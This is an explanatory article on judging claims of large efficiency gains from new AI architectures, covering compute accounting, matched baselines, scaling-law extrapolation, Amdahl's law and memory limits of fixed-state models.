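# Judging claims of 10x to 100x efficiency gains from new AI architectures before they are demonstrated

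## What is being claimed when a method is called 10 or 100 times more efficient?

To call an artificial intelligence (AI) method more efficient is to claim that it does the work of an existing method with less of some resource, such as computation, electricity, money or time. Researchers and companies often publish such claims, with gains ranging from a few per cent to a thousandfold. Forecasters of AI progress and the people who pay for data centres have to judge the large claims before anyone has tried the methods on a big model. Much of the early confusion arises because "efficient" can refer to at least eight different quantities.

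### Training, use and architecture

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token by putting the text through a long series of multiplications and additions with stored numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of parameters. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP.

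In training, developers start with random parameters and feed the model a great deal of text. At each token, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. The loss is the average error on text that the developers kept out of training, so lower is better. When the model is in use, which is called inference, the parameters stay fixed. The model reads a prompt and writes a reply one token at a time, with a new pass through the network for each token.

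As a rule of thumb, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives about 2N FLOPs per token to run a model with N parameters and about 6N to train it. Training takes more because computing the corrections to the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, while writing a 500-token reply takes about 10¹³. Training uses as much compute as about six billion replies, so whether training or running the model uses more in total depends on how much people use it.

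An architecture is the design of a network, meaning the operations it applies to its input and how they connect. Before 2017, the usual architecture for text was the recurrent network, and the best-known kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Small learned "gates" control what it erases from the summary, adds to it and passes on. Because the network must finish each token before starting the next, it cannot process the tokens of a single text in parallel across the thousands of arithmetic units on a modern chip, however few FLOPs the work takes.

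*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the running summary and introduced the transformer, a network that relates tokens through attention alone. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the others to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. Each token draws directly on the others, or only on the earlier ones in a model that writes text. With no running summary to update token by token, a chip can process a whole training text at once.

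The number of token pairs that attention compares grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of n tokens, with d numbers per token, an attention layer needs on the order of n²·d operations in a fixed number of steps, while a recurrent layer needs on the order of n·d² operations in n successive steps. Attention therefore takes fewer operations only when the text is shorter than d tokens. A transformer can process tokens in parallel during training and when reading a prompt, but it still writes its reply one token at a time. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

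### Eight quantities behind one word

Suppose a laboratory announces a method called Heron that trains a model to the same loss on a hundredth of the text by going over that text a hundred times. Heron and the figures below are fictional. The figures assume 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second and draw one kilowatt.

| Quantity | What it counts | Ordinary model | With Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
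| Training data | different tokens the developer must collect | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| Training compute | FLOPs to train the model once | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²² |
| Wall-clock time | hours from the start of training to the end | 42 | 42 |
| Energy | electricity for the training run | 42 MWh | 42 MWh |
| Parameters | stored numbers in the model | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Memory | space for the parameters, at two bytes each | 20 GB | 20 GB |
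| Running cost per token | FLOPs to write one token | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Cost per finished task | FLOPs per success, at 500 tokens a try and one success in two tries | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ |

"A hundred times more data-efficient" would be a true description of Heron. A firm running out of training text would want it badly, but it would be no use to a firm worried about its electricity bill.

Real methods split in similar ways. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, compared the ordinary transformer with two variants. One, the Universal Transformer, uses the same parameters again in every layer; it looks economical by parameter count and saves no FLOPs or time. The Switch Transformer sends each token through one of many sub-networks, so it looks wasteful by parameter count and good by FLOPs and speed. The ranking reverses with the yardstick. They also timed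 an image model that cuts pictures into patches. Moving from the smallest patches to the largest lowered its FLOPs by a factor of 84 and its time per image by a factor of 65, while the parameter count went up by a tenth. (That comparison leaves accuracy aside.)

"Faster" can mean higher throughput or lower latency. A system that finishes a batch of 100 requests in one second has a throughput of 100 requests per second, but each user still has a latency of one second. An operator can raise throughput by enlarging the batch without getting anyone an answer sooner. A FLOP count doesn't determine either measure. *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out that it doesn't reflect how far the operations can run in parallel.

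For a buyer, the figure that matters is usually the cost per finished task, which is the price per token times the tokens per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. A model whose tokens are ten times cheaper saves nothing if it needs five times as many per attempt and succeeds on 40% of attempts, compared with 80% for the old model.

### One component, the whole system, and other causes

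Many claims of large efficiency gains describe only one component of a model. If attention accounts for a fifth of a model's computation, a method that cuts attention's computation a thousandfold reduces the total by about a fifth, a gain of about 1.25x. Attention's share grows with the length of the text. According to the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, comparing tokens takes as much computation as everything else only when the number of tokens reaches twelve times the model's width (the number of values it keeps per token). For a width of 8,192, that is about 98,000 tokens, far longer than an ordinary chat.

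One product can therefore come with several very different factors. At the launch of SubQ, a model from the startup Subquadratic, Dangel (2026), in *Introducing SubQ*, claimed almost 1,000 times less attention compute at 12 million tokens. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's figure of more than 50 times lower cost at 1 million tokens. Harvey (2026), in *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*, put the cost at roughly a fifth of that of leading models. These figures need not conflict, since the first covers only attention and the second only inputs of 1 million tokens.

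Costs also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with architecture. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, an early language model. Nanochat, a recent small model from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, a reduction of about 600x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly splits this reduction into 6x from cheaper chips, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from code that suits the hardware better, and 8x from better training text. The split is a guess, and its author disclaims expertise. If it is roughly right, architecture explains at most part of the 5x from better learning algorithms.

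Energy figures need the same care. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the energy for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, attributes 23x to model improvements and 1.4x to keeping the hardware busier. "Model improvements" is a broad category, and Elsworth and colleagues describe several ways to save energy without a new architecture, such as processing many prompts together or having a small model draft words that a large one then checks. The energy figure also depends on what is counted. The 0.24 watt-hours includes idle machines, ordinary processors and data centre overhead. The narrower method common in earlier studies, which counts mainly the active AI chips, gives 0.10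 watt-hours for the same prompt. Comparing an old figure from the broader method with a new one from the narrower method could therefore show a 2.4x gain even if energy use had not changed.

### The five blanks

No one can sensibly put a probability on an efficiency claim until it specifies which resource is saved, against which baseline, at what quality, at what scale, and by what date.

The choice of baseline alone can change the factor. In the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train their large model for English-to-French translation. It scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best rival single network had used 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach 40.56, and the best rival ensemble, a group of networks working together, had used 1.2 × 10²¹ to reach 41.29. The same training run was therefore a 5x gain over the single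 network and a 52x gain over the ensemble, with a better score than either. A forecaster wants a matched baseline, which is the existing method tuned as carefully as the new one and compared on the same task, data, hardware and budget.

Efficiency comparisons should hold quality equal, because otherwise the saving may come only from accepting a worse model. Dehghani and colleagues reject claims of the form "almost as good at a fraction of the training cost", because nobody has tuned the older method for efficiency and it might do as well if somebody did. The size of the gain also depends on the quality level chosen. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers and measured how much less compute the transformer needed to reach a given loss, a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain. It was 7.9x at a lenient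 target and 29x at a stricter one.

A stricter target takes more compute to reach, so those two numbers are also evidence about how the gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77x at 2017 compute levels. Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same factor at every size. A result on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one until we know whether the gain from that change depends on scale, and it could overstate or understate the gain on the large model.

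The date of the comparison matters because existing models keep getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by 5x to 10x a year. If a method is ten times cheaper than today's models but takes twelve months to reach customers, its price advantage by then may be between 2x and none.

A claim from August 2026 can be broken down by resource, baseline, quality, scale and date. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway, costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The resource is the token cost of running the model, and the baseline is GPT-5.6 Luna, an entry-level model, on its low setting. The quality is a score of almost 30% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, slightly below the baseline's score, and the scale is 150 million parameters. The claim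 doesn't include a date.

A gain is demonstrated once someone other than the claimant has reproduced it against a matched baseline, at the scale and on the tasks the claim covers. A company may use a method profitably in its own products for years without meeting this standard. Each figure must also meet it separately. For example, Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports that the data firm Appen backed some of SubQ's numbers. SubQ also claimed that the computation needed to choose which tokens to compare grows only in proportion to the text's length, and the article reports that this was still unverified.

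### What depends on the answer

Forecasters often use "effective compute", which a newsletter essay from the research organisation Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A real tenfold gain in training is then equivalent to having ten times the chips. The essay's author guesses that better algorithms and data together already cut the compute needed for a given capability by about 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. One extra tenfold step would bring capabilities forward by a year on the central guess, by more than three years at the low end of the range, and by seven months at the high end. If the step is already part of that trend, it would not bring them forward at all. A gain that others can copy easily also shortens the time before competitors catch up, and before less well-funded groups can train models with dangerous abilities.

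A more efficient method may not reduce spending on chips. *The Price of Progress* found that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so a laboratory may spend its savings on a stronger model and buy as many chips as before. The effect also depends on whether the gain is in training or in running the model. An operator planning a data centre for a fixed number of users, at a fixed quality, needs roughly a tenth as many chips if the running cost per token falls tenfold, but the same number as before if the whole gain was in training.

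## How is a gain measured against a matched baseline?

For training, the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. This ratio can change with the compute budget, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to reach the loss that the old method reaches with C. When a company announces a "10x" gain, it gives the value of this function at only one budget.

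### From two loss curves to a multiplier

Training both methods at full size would answer the question, at a price few can pay. Researchers therefore train a series of small models of each kind and fit a scaling law, a curve that gives loss as a function of compute. A common form is

loss = E + a · C^(−α)

E is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. The other term is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as compute grows.

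Suppose the old method has reducible loss a · C^(−α), the new one has b · C^(−β), and both have the same floor. The old method gets C and the new one gets C/f. Their losses are equal when

b · (C/f)^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

The floor has cancelled. Raising both sides to the power −1/β and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two reducible-loss curves are then parallel straight lines, and the gain is the horizontal distance between them. If the exponents differ, the lines have different slopes and the gain grows or shrinks with compute. Here is a gain of 2x at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, carried up to larger budgets under three ratios of the exponents:

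| Old method's compute | α/β = 0.8 | α/β = 1 | α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 10¹⁹ | 5x | 2x | 1.3x |
| 10²¹ | 13x | 2x | 0.8x |
| 10²³ | 32x | 2x | 0.5x |

A researcher who runs only the smallest experiment can't tell these cases apart, even though one ends in a 32-fold saving and another in a method that needs twice the compute of the one it was meant to replace.

The formula takes C to be the old method's compute budget, and this choice affects the measured gain even when the pair of curves is the same. In the first column, a developer who would have used 10²³ FLOPs on the old method needs only 1/32 as much compute to match that result with the new one. But if the developer uses 10²³ FLOPs on the *new* method, the old method would need 75 times as much compute to match the resulting model.

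The shared floor is also an assumption. It should hold when both methods predict the same text with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), but researchers have to estimate the floor's value from the fit. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 and cite other estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for web text. If one method levels off at a higher loss than the other, the gain is undefined below that level, because the worse method can't reach those losses with any amount of compute.

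### Do new architectures change the slope?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that new architectures mostly don't change the scaling exponents. On their account, general features of today's language models fix the exponents, whatever the details of the data or the design, and a new architecture can change only the coefficients. They leave open that a different kind of model might have better exponents. If they are right about current models, a tenfold gain at large scale must already appear in full in a small experiment, and a 1.3x gain in a small experiment will still be 1.3x at large scale.

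*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence against the strict version of this view. It compares eight designs trained at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. A deeper, narrower transformer gave a constant gain of 1.08x across this range, which is a parallel shift. The gain from a transformer that adds layers partway through training rose from 1.30x to 1.55x over the same range. A further run, at eight times the largest budget used in the fit, had a slightly lower loss than the fitted curve predicted.

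The slopes differ very little, though. Chen and colleagues project that the growing model's gain will rise from 1.6x at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 2.7x at 10²⁵, their figure for a modern training run. That implies a ratio α/β of about 0.95. At that rate, the gain would reach 10x beyond 10³⁶ FLOPs. A method can therefore improve the scaling exponent without ever producing a tenfold saving.

### How small differences in loss become large factors

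Loss falls slowly with compute, so matching a small improvement in loss takes a lot more compute. If two methods have parallel scaling curves with α = 0.05, and the new method's reducible loss is 1% lower at equal compute, the gain is (1/0.99)^(1/0.05), or about 1.22x. For a 10x gain, the reducible loss must be about 11% lower, and for a 100x gain, about 21% lower.

The differences look even smaller in the loss that researchers report. With a floor of 1.9 and a loss of 3.0, the reducible part is 1.1, and a tenfold gain lowers the loss to 2.88.

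Errors in measuring loss grow in the same way when converted to compute. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for testing new architectures and provides scaling laws for two baselines. The fitted curves differ from the measured losses by about 0.25% on average. At a loss of 3.0, with the floor and exponent above, this error is equivalent to about 15% of compute. It could create or hide a 1.1x gain but not a 10x gain, at least at budgets that have been tested. Large false gains are more likely to come from a badly chosen baseline or from extending the curves too far.

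### What has to match

The most common worry is that the baseline was tuned less carefully than the new method. Every training run depends on settings that the developer chooses by trial and error. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. If a researcher spends months tuning the new method and an afternoon tuning the old one, the measured gain will include the effect of the extra tuning.

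The best published recipe for LSTMs calls for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Gundlach and colleagues found that one of their small LSTMs reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout, and 5.9 without it once they had retuned the learning rate. On their fitted curve for LSTMs, that gap corresponds to about eight times the compute, though this is a rough estimate because both losses lie outside the range of the fit. If they had followed the published recipe, they would have credited the transformer with a large gain that was due to the LSTM's dropout setting.

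Unequal tuning can also hurt the new method. One of Chen and colleagues' variants adds a step between groups of layers that rescales the running values and mixes in the output of the early layers. When it used the ordinary transformer's settings instead of its own, its loss was 0.0078 higher and the improvement in slope disappeared. ArchSpace allows three levels of tuning effort, from reusing the baseline's settings to a full search for each architecture. Reusing the baseline's settings is reasonable for a small change to a familiar design, but it could hide a real gain from a radically new one.

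A matched baseline needs the same training data as the new model. Chen and colleagues cite HRM-Text, a model with one billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train and competes with open models two to seven times its size on reasoning tests. It was trained on pairs of instructions and answers instead of raw text, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from its architecture. The tokenizer has to match as well, because loss is averaged per token, so changing the tokenizer changes the loss.

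Batch size is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. A size that suits one training method may work badly for another. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD, an older rule for adjusting parameters, at batch sizes over 128. But at a batch size of 64, SGD needed only 1.67 times the compute of AdamW, the usual modern rule.

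A fair comparison gives each method its own best training length, even if the two then train on different numbers of tokens. A fixed budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many, and the best split depends on the architecture. Chen and colleagues found that the best split was 5 tokens per parameter for their ordinary transformer and 7 to 8 for the versions that grow. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tests a wide range of splits by training every architecture at seven model sizes and five training lengths, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

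The timing of the measurement also matters. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and loss drops as they do. Wang and colleagues compare only finished runs, because a model that is ahead partway through training can finish behind.

Quality is the hardest thing to match, because users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. ArchSpace therefore adds a second phase, in which contributors train models with one billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens and test them on reasoning and question answering. They then train the models on longer texts and test them again. The measured gain can depend on how quality is measured. In Chen and colleagues' extrapolations, the growing model's advantage over the ordinary transformer is 2.5x to 3.5x when both must match the benchmark scores of various GPT-3 models, compared with 1.8x on loss at the budget of their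 largest run.

### Equal loss, equal compute or equal time

Comparing the compute two architectures need to reach the same loss gives the efficiency gain directly, so it suits claims about compute savings. Comparing their losses at the same compute is easier, because the experimenter knows in advance how long each run will last. It suits a developer who has a fixed amount of compute and wants the best model. But it gives a difference in loss, and converting that into an efficiency factor requires the slope of a fitted curve of loss against compute.

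Anyone who rents chips by the hour cares about equal time on the same hardware, and a modification can cut training time much more than it cuts FLOPs. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps, took the unmodified model's final loss as the target, and counted the steps each modified model needed to reach it. One modification, FlashAttention, computes ordinary attention in blocks to avoid slow transfers between a chip's memories. Its compute gain was only 1.06x on the smaller model and 1.00x on the larger, as expected, since it does nearly the same arithmetic. But it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes on the smaller model and from 484 to 320 on the larger.

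Sanderson and colleagues also tested multi-query attention, which makes the parallel attention calculations within a layer share one set of keys and values. It was a loss in training compute on the smaller model, at 0.67x, and close to neutral on the larger one. Its benefit comes when the model is in use, where they cite a twelvefold cut in the time to write a token, so judging it by a matched comparison on training compute would have meant rejecting it.

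Reporting a gain in both FLOPs and hours takes little extra work. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, fits every scaling law once in FLOPs and once in hours on identical hardware. *Olmo Hybrid* also reports how many fewer tokens an architecture needs than a transformer of the same size. This token saving equals the compute saving only if both models use the same number of FLOPs per token.

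### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues applied the method to the move from LSTMs to transformers, the largest architectural change in recent language modelling. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. For each family, they tried eight learning rates at eleven widths in short runs, then fitted a rule that gives the best rate for any size. They also built a "Retro" transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017, including the modern ways of marking a token's position and keeping the network's internal values in range.

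Gundlach and colleagues then trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point. The lower edge of all the training curves gave the best loss at each compute budget. They subtracted the floor of 1.9 from these losses and fitted a power law to the results from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upwards.

The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Their ratio is 0.72, so by the formula above the transformer's gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. That is why the gain in these experiments was larger at the stricter loss target.

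The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same as the modern transformer's 0.093. But the ratio of the two exponents is 0.96, about the same as the ratio Chen and colleagues present as a change of slope. Over six orders of magnitude, this difference would multiply the gain by about 1.8. Whether researchers call a gain constant or growing may depend on how much drift they are willing to ignore.

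A forecaster can compare a new claim with these ratios. If a method shows a 1.5x gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs and its inventors expect 10x at 10²⁶, α/β must be about 0.86 for them to be right. That is a much bigger change of slope than Chen and colleagues measured, and about half as big as the change from the LSTM to the transformer. A change that large is possible, but the inventors should be able to show it across a few small compute budgets.

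The largest runs in the LSTM study used between 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, almost five orders of magnitude further, to estimate progress up to 2023. In an essay on an earlier version of the study, Epoch AI calls a similar extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence on scale might change with scale.

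The study's sensitivity test supports the worry. The central estimate for all the improvements together is 3,360x at 2023 compute budgets. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs at its measured value, moves the estimate to anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, far smaller than a 25% change in the gap. The main uncertainty is whether someone could train a better LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that they found very little research on scaling LSTMs and could not search all the settings at every model size. They did find that a two-layer LSTM performed worse than the one-layer version.

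The short, 128-token sequences may have understated the transformer's advantage, because LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens. But the LSTM's gradients reached back only 32 tokens, an old way to save computation that might have held it back and so overstated the advantage. It's safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage grew with compute in the range tested, but its size at a thousand times that compute is much less certain.

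### Why gains combine to less than their product

Multiplying separately measured gains can overstate the total, so a 2x gain, a 3x gain and another 2x gain may not add up to 12x. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements separately by swapping one part of a small modern transformer for an alternative and seeing how much more compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, came to 21.7x, but a direct comparison showed that the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

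Almost all of the shortfall comes from the four changes that separate the Retro from the modern transformer. Separately they multiply to 3.55x, but together they gave only 1.33x. (Dividing these out leaves about 6x for the move from the LSTM to the Retro transformer on either method.)

Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an analogy. A modern car fitted with a Ford Model T engine may run worse than a Model T did, because nothing else in the car suits that engine. Judging the modern engine by this experiment would give it too much credit. A network's parts have also adapted to one another, so replacing one part with its predecessor lowers performance by more than that part contributed to the progress. Overlap between changes would have a similar effect, because if two changes both make training more stable, the second one added has less instability left to fix.

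The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. The 1.33x comes from the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the four changes together gave 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x, while the total gain over the LSTM fell to 5.9x. Sanderson and colleagues also found a mild shortfall. On their smaller model, three changes with separate gains of 1.84x, 1.87x and 1.06x gave 3.48x together, compared with a product of about 3.65x. On their larger model, the combined gain was 1.80x, compared with a predicted 1.92x. A product of separately measured gains is therefore best read as an upper estimate, since the combined gains in these comparisons fell short of it by between a few per cent and well over half.

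### The choice of reference

Chen and colleagues compared their architecture with both an old reference and a current one. Their largest model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute. They call this comparison indicative. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was trained on different data, and its score is someone else's estimate. Against an ordinary transformer trained on the same data and tuned equally carefully, the gain was 1.8x, so roughly a factor of ten in the twentyfold gain has nothing to do with the new architecture.

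When gains grow with scale, the choice of baseline also changes how fast progress appears to be. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, with more compute every year but the same design. On the same measure, the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to rise by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger compute budget, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

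The flat line in this example depends on a disputed number. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the mixture-of-experts gain over ordinary transformers grows with compute, reaching an estimated 7x at 10²² FLOPs in one and 20x at 10²⁰ in the other. If either is right, the developer's efficiency would seem to rise against ordinary transformers too, though more slowly than against LSTMs.

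The useful baseline for a claim about the future is the best method a well-informed competitor would use today, though an older one is fine for studying history. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) notes that architectures can change rank as budgets grow, even when their training is matched, so the best competing architecture at a small budget may not be the best at a large one.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

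1. Is the baseline the strongest method in current use, and not merely the best-known one?
2. Did both methods learn from the same text, with the same tokenizer, and predict the same held-out text?
3. Did the experimenters tune each method separately, with similar numbers of trial runs, and do they report the trials that failed?
4. Did each method get its own best split between model size and training text, and do all the readings come from finished runs?
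5. Are there results at several budgets? ArchSpace asks for five, with the largest a hundred times the smallest.
6. Did the fitted curve predict a larger run that played no part in the fit?
7. Do the authors state the budget at which the gain applies, and whose budget it is, the old method's or the new one's?
8. Do they give the gain in hours on identical chips as well as in FLOPs?
9. Does the advantage survive longer training and show up on tasks that users care about?
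10. If the claim covers several changes, did anyone measure them together?

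## Which claims can be tested by calculation, before any experiment?

A forecaster can reject some claims, and lower the estimated gain for others, without running a matched comparison, which takes chips and months of work. If a method speeds up only part of a model, the forecaster can calculate the most it could save across the whole model. Other limits come from the hardware, the number of bits a memory can hold, and the theory of computation.

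### A faster part and the whole

Suppose one part of the work makes up a share p of the total cost, and a new method makes that part s times cheaper. The rest still costs 1 − p and the improved part now costs p/s, so the whole becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even if the improved part no longer uses any resources, the overall gain can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is that part's original share of resource use. A tenfold overall gain therefore requires improving a part that accounted for at least 90% of resource use, and a hundredfold gain requires one that accounted for at least 99%.

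Counting operations gives attention's share of the compute. Each layer of a standard transformer of width d has about 12d² parameters, which take 24d² FLOPs per token at the usual two FLOPs each. Comparing tokens takes additional compute. For the token at position t, the network multiplies a query with t keys and then adds up t weighted values, and each step takes 2td FLOPs. Over a text of n tokens, t averages n/2, so the two steps together take 2nd FLOPs per token. Dividing this by 24d² gives a ratio of n/(12d), which reaches 1 at the threshold of about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192.

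Kaplan and colleagues assume here that attention works at the full width d and that each layer's feed-forward network is four times as wide. The training formula in *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, gives the same ratio because training triples both kinds of work. In models where each token also draws on later ones, the number of comparisons doubles and the ratio becomes n/(6d), as *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) points out.

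Now take a method that cuts attention's compute 1,000-fold at 12 million tokens, as Subquadratic claims for SubQ, and put it in a model with a width of 8,192. At that length, ordinary attention costs 122 times as much as all the other operations together. The total falls from 123 units to 1.12, a saving of about 110x. The saving on shorter texts depends on how the new method's cost grows. If it grows in proportion to the text, its cost per token stays at 0.12 units, while the cost of ordinary attention shrinks with the text:

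| Text length in tokens | Ordinary attention relative to other operations | Saving on attention | Saving on the whole | Saving if attention were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.12 | none | none | 1.1x |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 8x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 1 million | 10 | 83x | 10x | 11x |
| 12 million | 122 | 1,000x | 110x | 123x |

Below 12,000 tokens, the new method would use more operations than ordinary attention. At a million tokens, eliminating all of attention's operations would reduce the total only 11-fold in a model this wide, so a fiftyfold saving can't come from attention alone. The possible saving is even smaller when training on short texts, because at 4,096 tokens attention adds only about 4% to the other operations.

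The table counts the FLOPs for reading a prompt. When the model writes, each new token attends to all the text before it, so the ratio rises to n/(6d) and the possible saving is larger. The table also assumes that the rival model uses full attention in every layer. If the rival uses it in only one layer out of four, and the substitute in the other layers needs almost no compute, eliminating all attention compute would reduce FLOPs by at most 3.5x at a million tokens.

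Amdahl's law also applies inside attention. In sparse attention, the model must first select the few tokens that each token will draw on. According to Verdict, Subquadratic's chief technology officer argues that the compute for this step in the Chinese company DeepSeek's method still grows with the square of the text's length, because the model scores every earlier token before it can ignore any. Suppose this scoring takes 2% as much compute as full attention. The compute for attention can then fall by at most 50x, however few tokens the model selects, and total compute at 12 million tokens can fall by at most 36x.

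### Gains with a ceiling

Every chip has a maximum number of FLOPs per second, and utilisation is the share of that maximum a program achieves. If a program runs at 40% utilisation, better code can speed up the same arithmetic on the same chip by at most 2.5x. A 10x gain from better utilisation is possible only if the baseline ran at 10% or less, which would make it a poor baseline.

Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to one would reduce the memory needed for parameters by 16x, but starting from four bits would reduce it by only 4x. A number stored on its own can't take less than one bit, and the model's performance may suffer long before that limit. The arithmetic gets faster only if the chip has circuits for such short numbers.

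*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that engineering of this kind could bring perhaps 20x over a hasty first version, and 3x over one that people have already improved for many months. It rejects the idea that such work could keep delivering another tenfold gain every two years, because of the ceilings. New chips raise those ceilings, but the resulting gains come from the hardware.

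The same essay describes how a firm might count a gain twice. The firm buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60% and record a 1.5x gain in efficiency. A forecaster who multiplies this 1.5x by the growth in chips will overestimate the firm's effective compute, because utilisation is no higher than it was before the purchase.

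### What a fixed memory can hold

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache that grows with the text. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog essay, estimates the cache at roughly 320 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters and a million tokens of text. Some designs replace the cache with a fixed-size memory, called the state, so that each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

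Linear attention shows how this works. Ordinary attention passes each score through an exponential function, so the network has to keep every key until the query arrives. Without that function, the output for a query q is the sum of (q·k)v over all earlier keys k and values v. The network can then add up the products of keys and values in advance, in a table S:

S ← S + k vᵀ, output = Sᵀ q

If q matches one stored key of length one and is perpendicular to all the others, the table returns exactly the right value. But in d dimensions, at most d keys can be perpendicular to one another. Once the table holds more than d pairs, some answers include parts of other values. Newer variants manage the table better by erasing old entries, but *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) notes that the table's shape still fixes how much it can hold.

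*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit on how much text any model with a fixed-size state can copy. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ different values, while a vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ texts of length L. If there are more texts than values, some texts leave the model in the same state, and it can't repeat all of them correctly. The chance of copying a random text perfectly is below 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. For example, 1,000 numbers of 32 bits hold 32,000 bits, and a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 2,000 tokens. Ordinary prose is more predictable and takes fewer bits per token, so the state can hold more of it, but the amount is still limited.

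*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) presents a similar limit as a trade-off between constant computation per token, constant memory, and recall that grows in proportion to the text. Under the paper's definitions, though, constant memory alone rules out such recall, even with unlimited computation. A model could still let its memory grow and read only a small part of it at each step.

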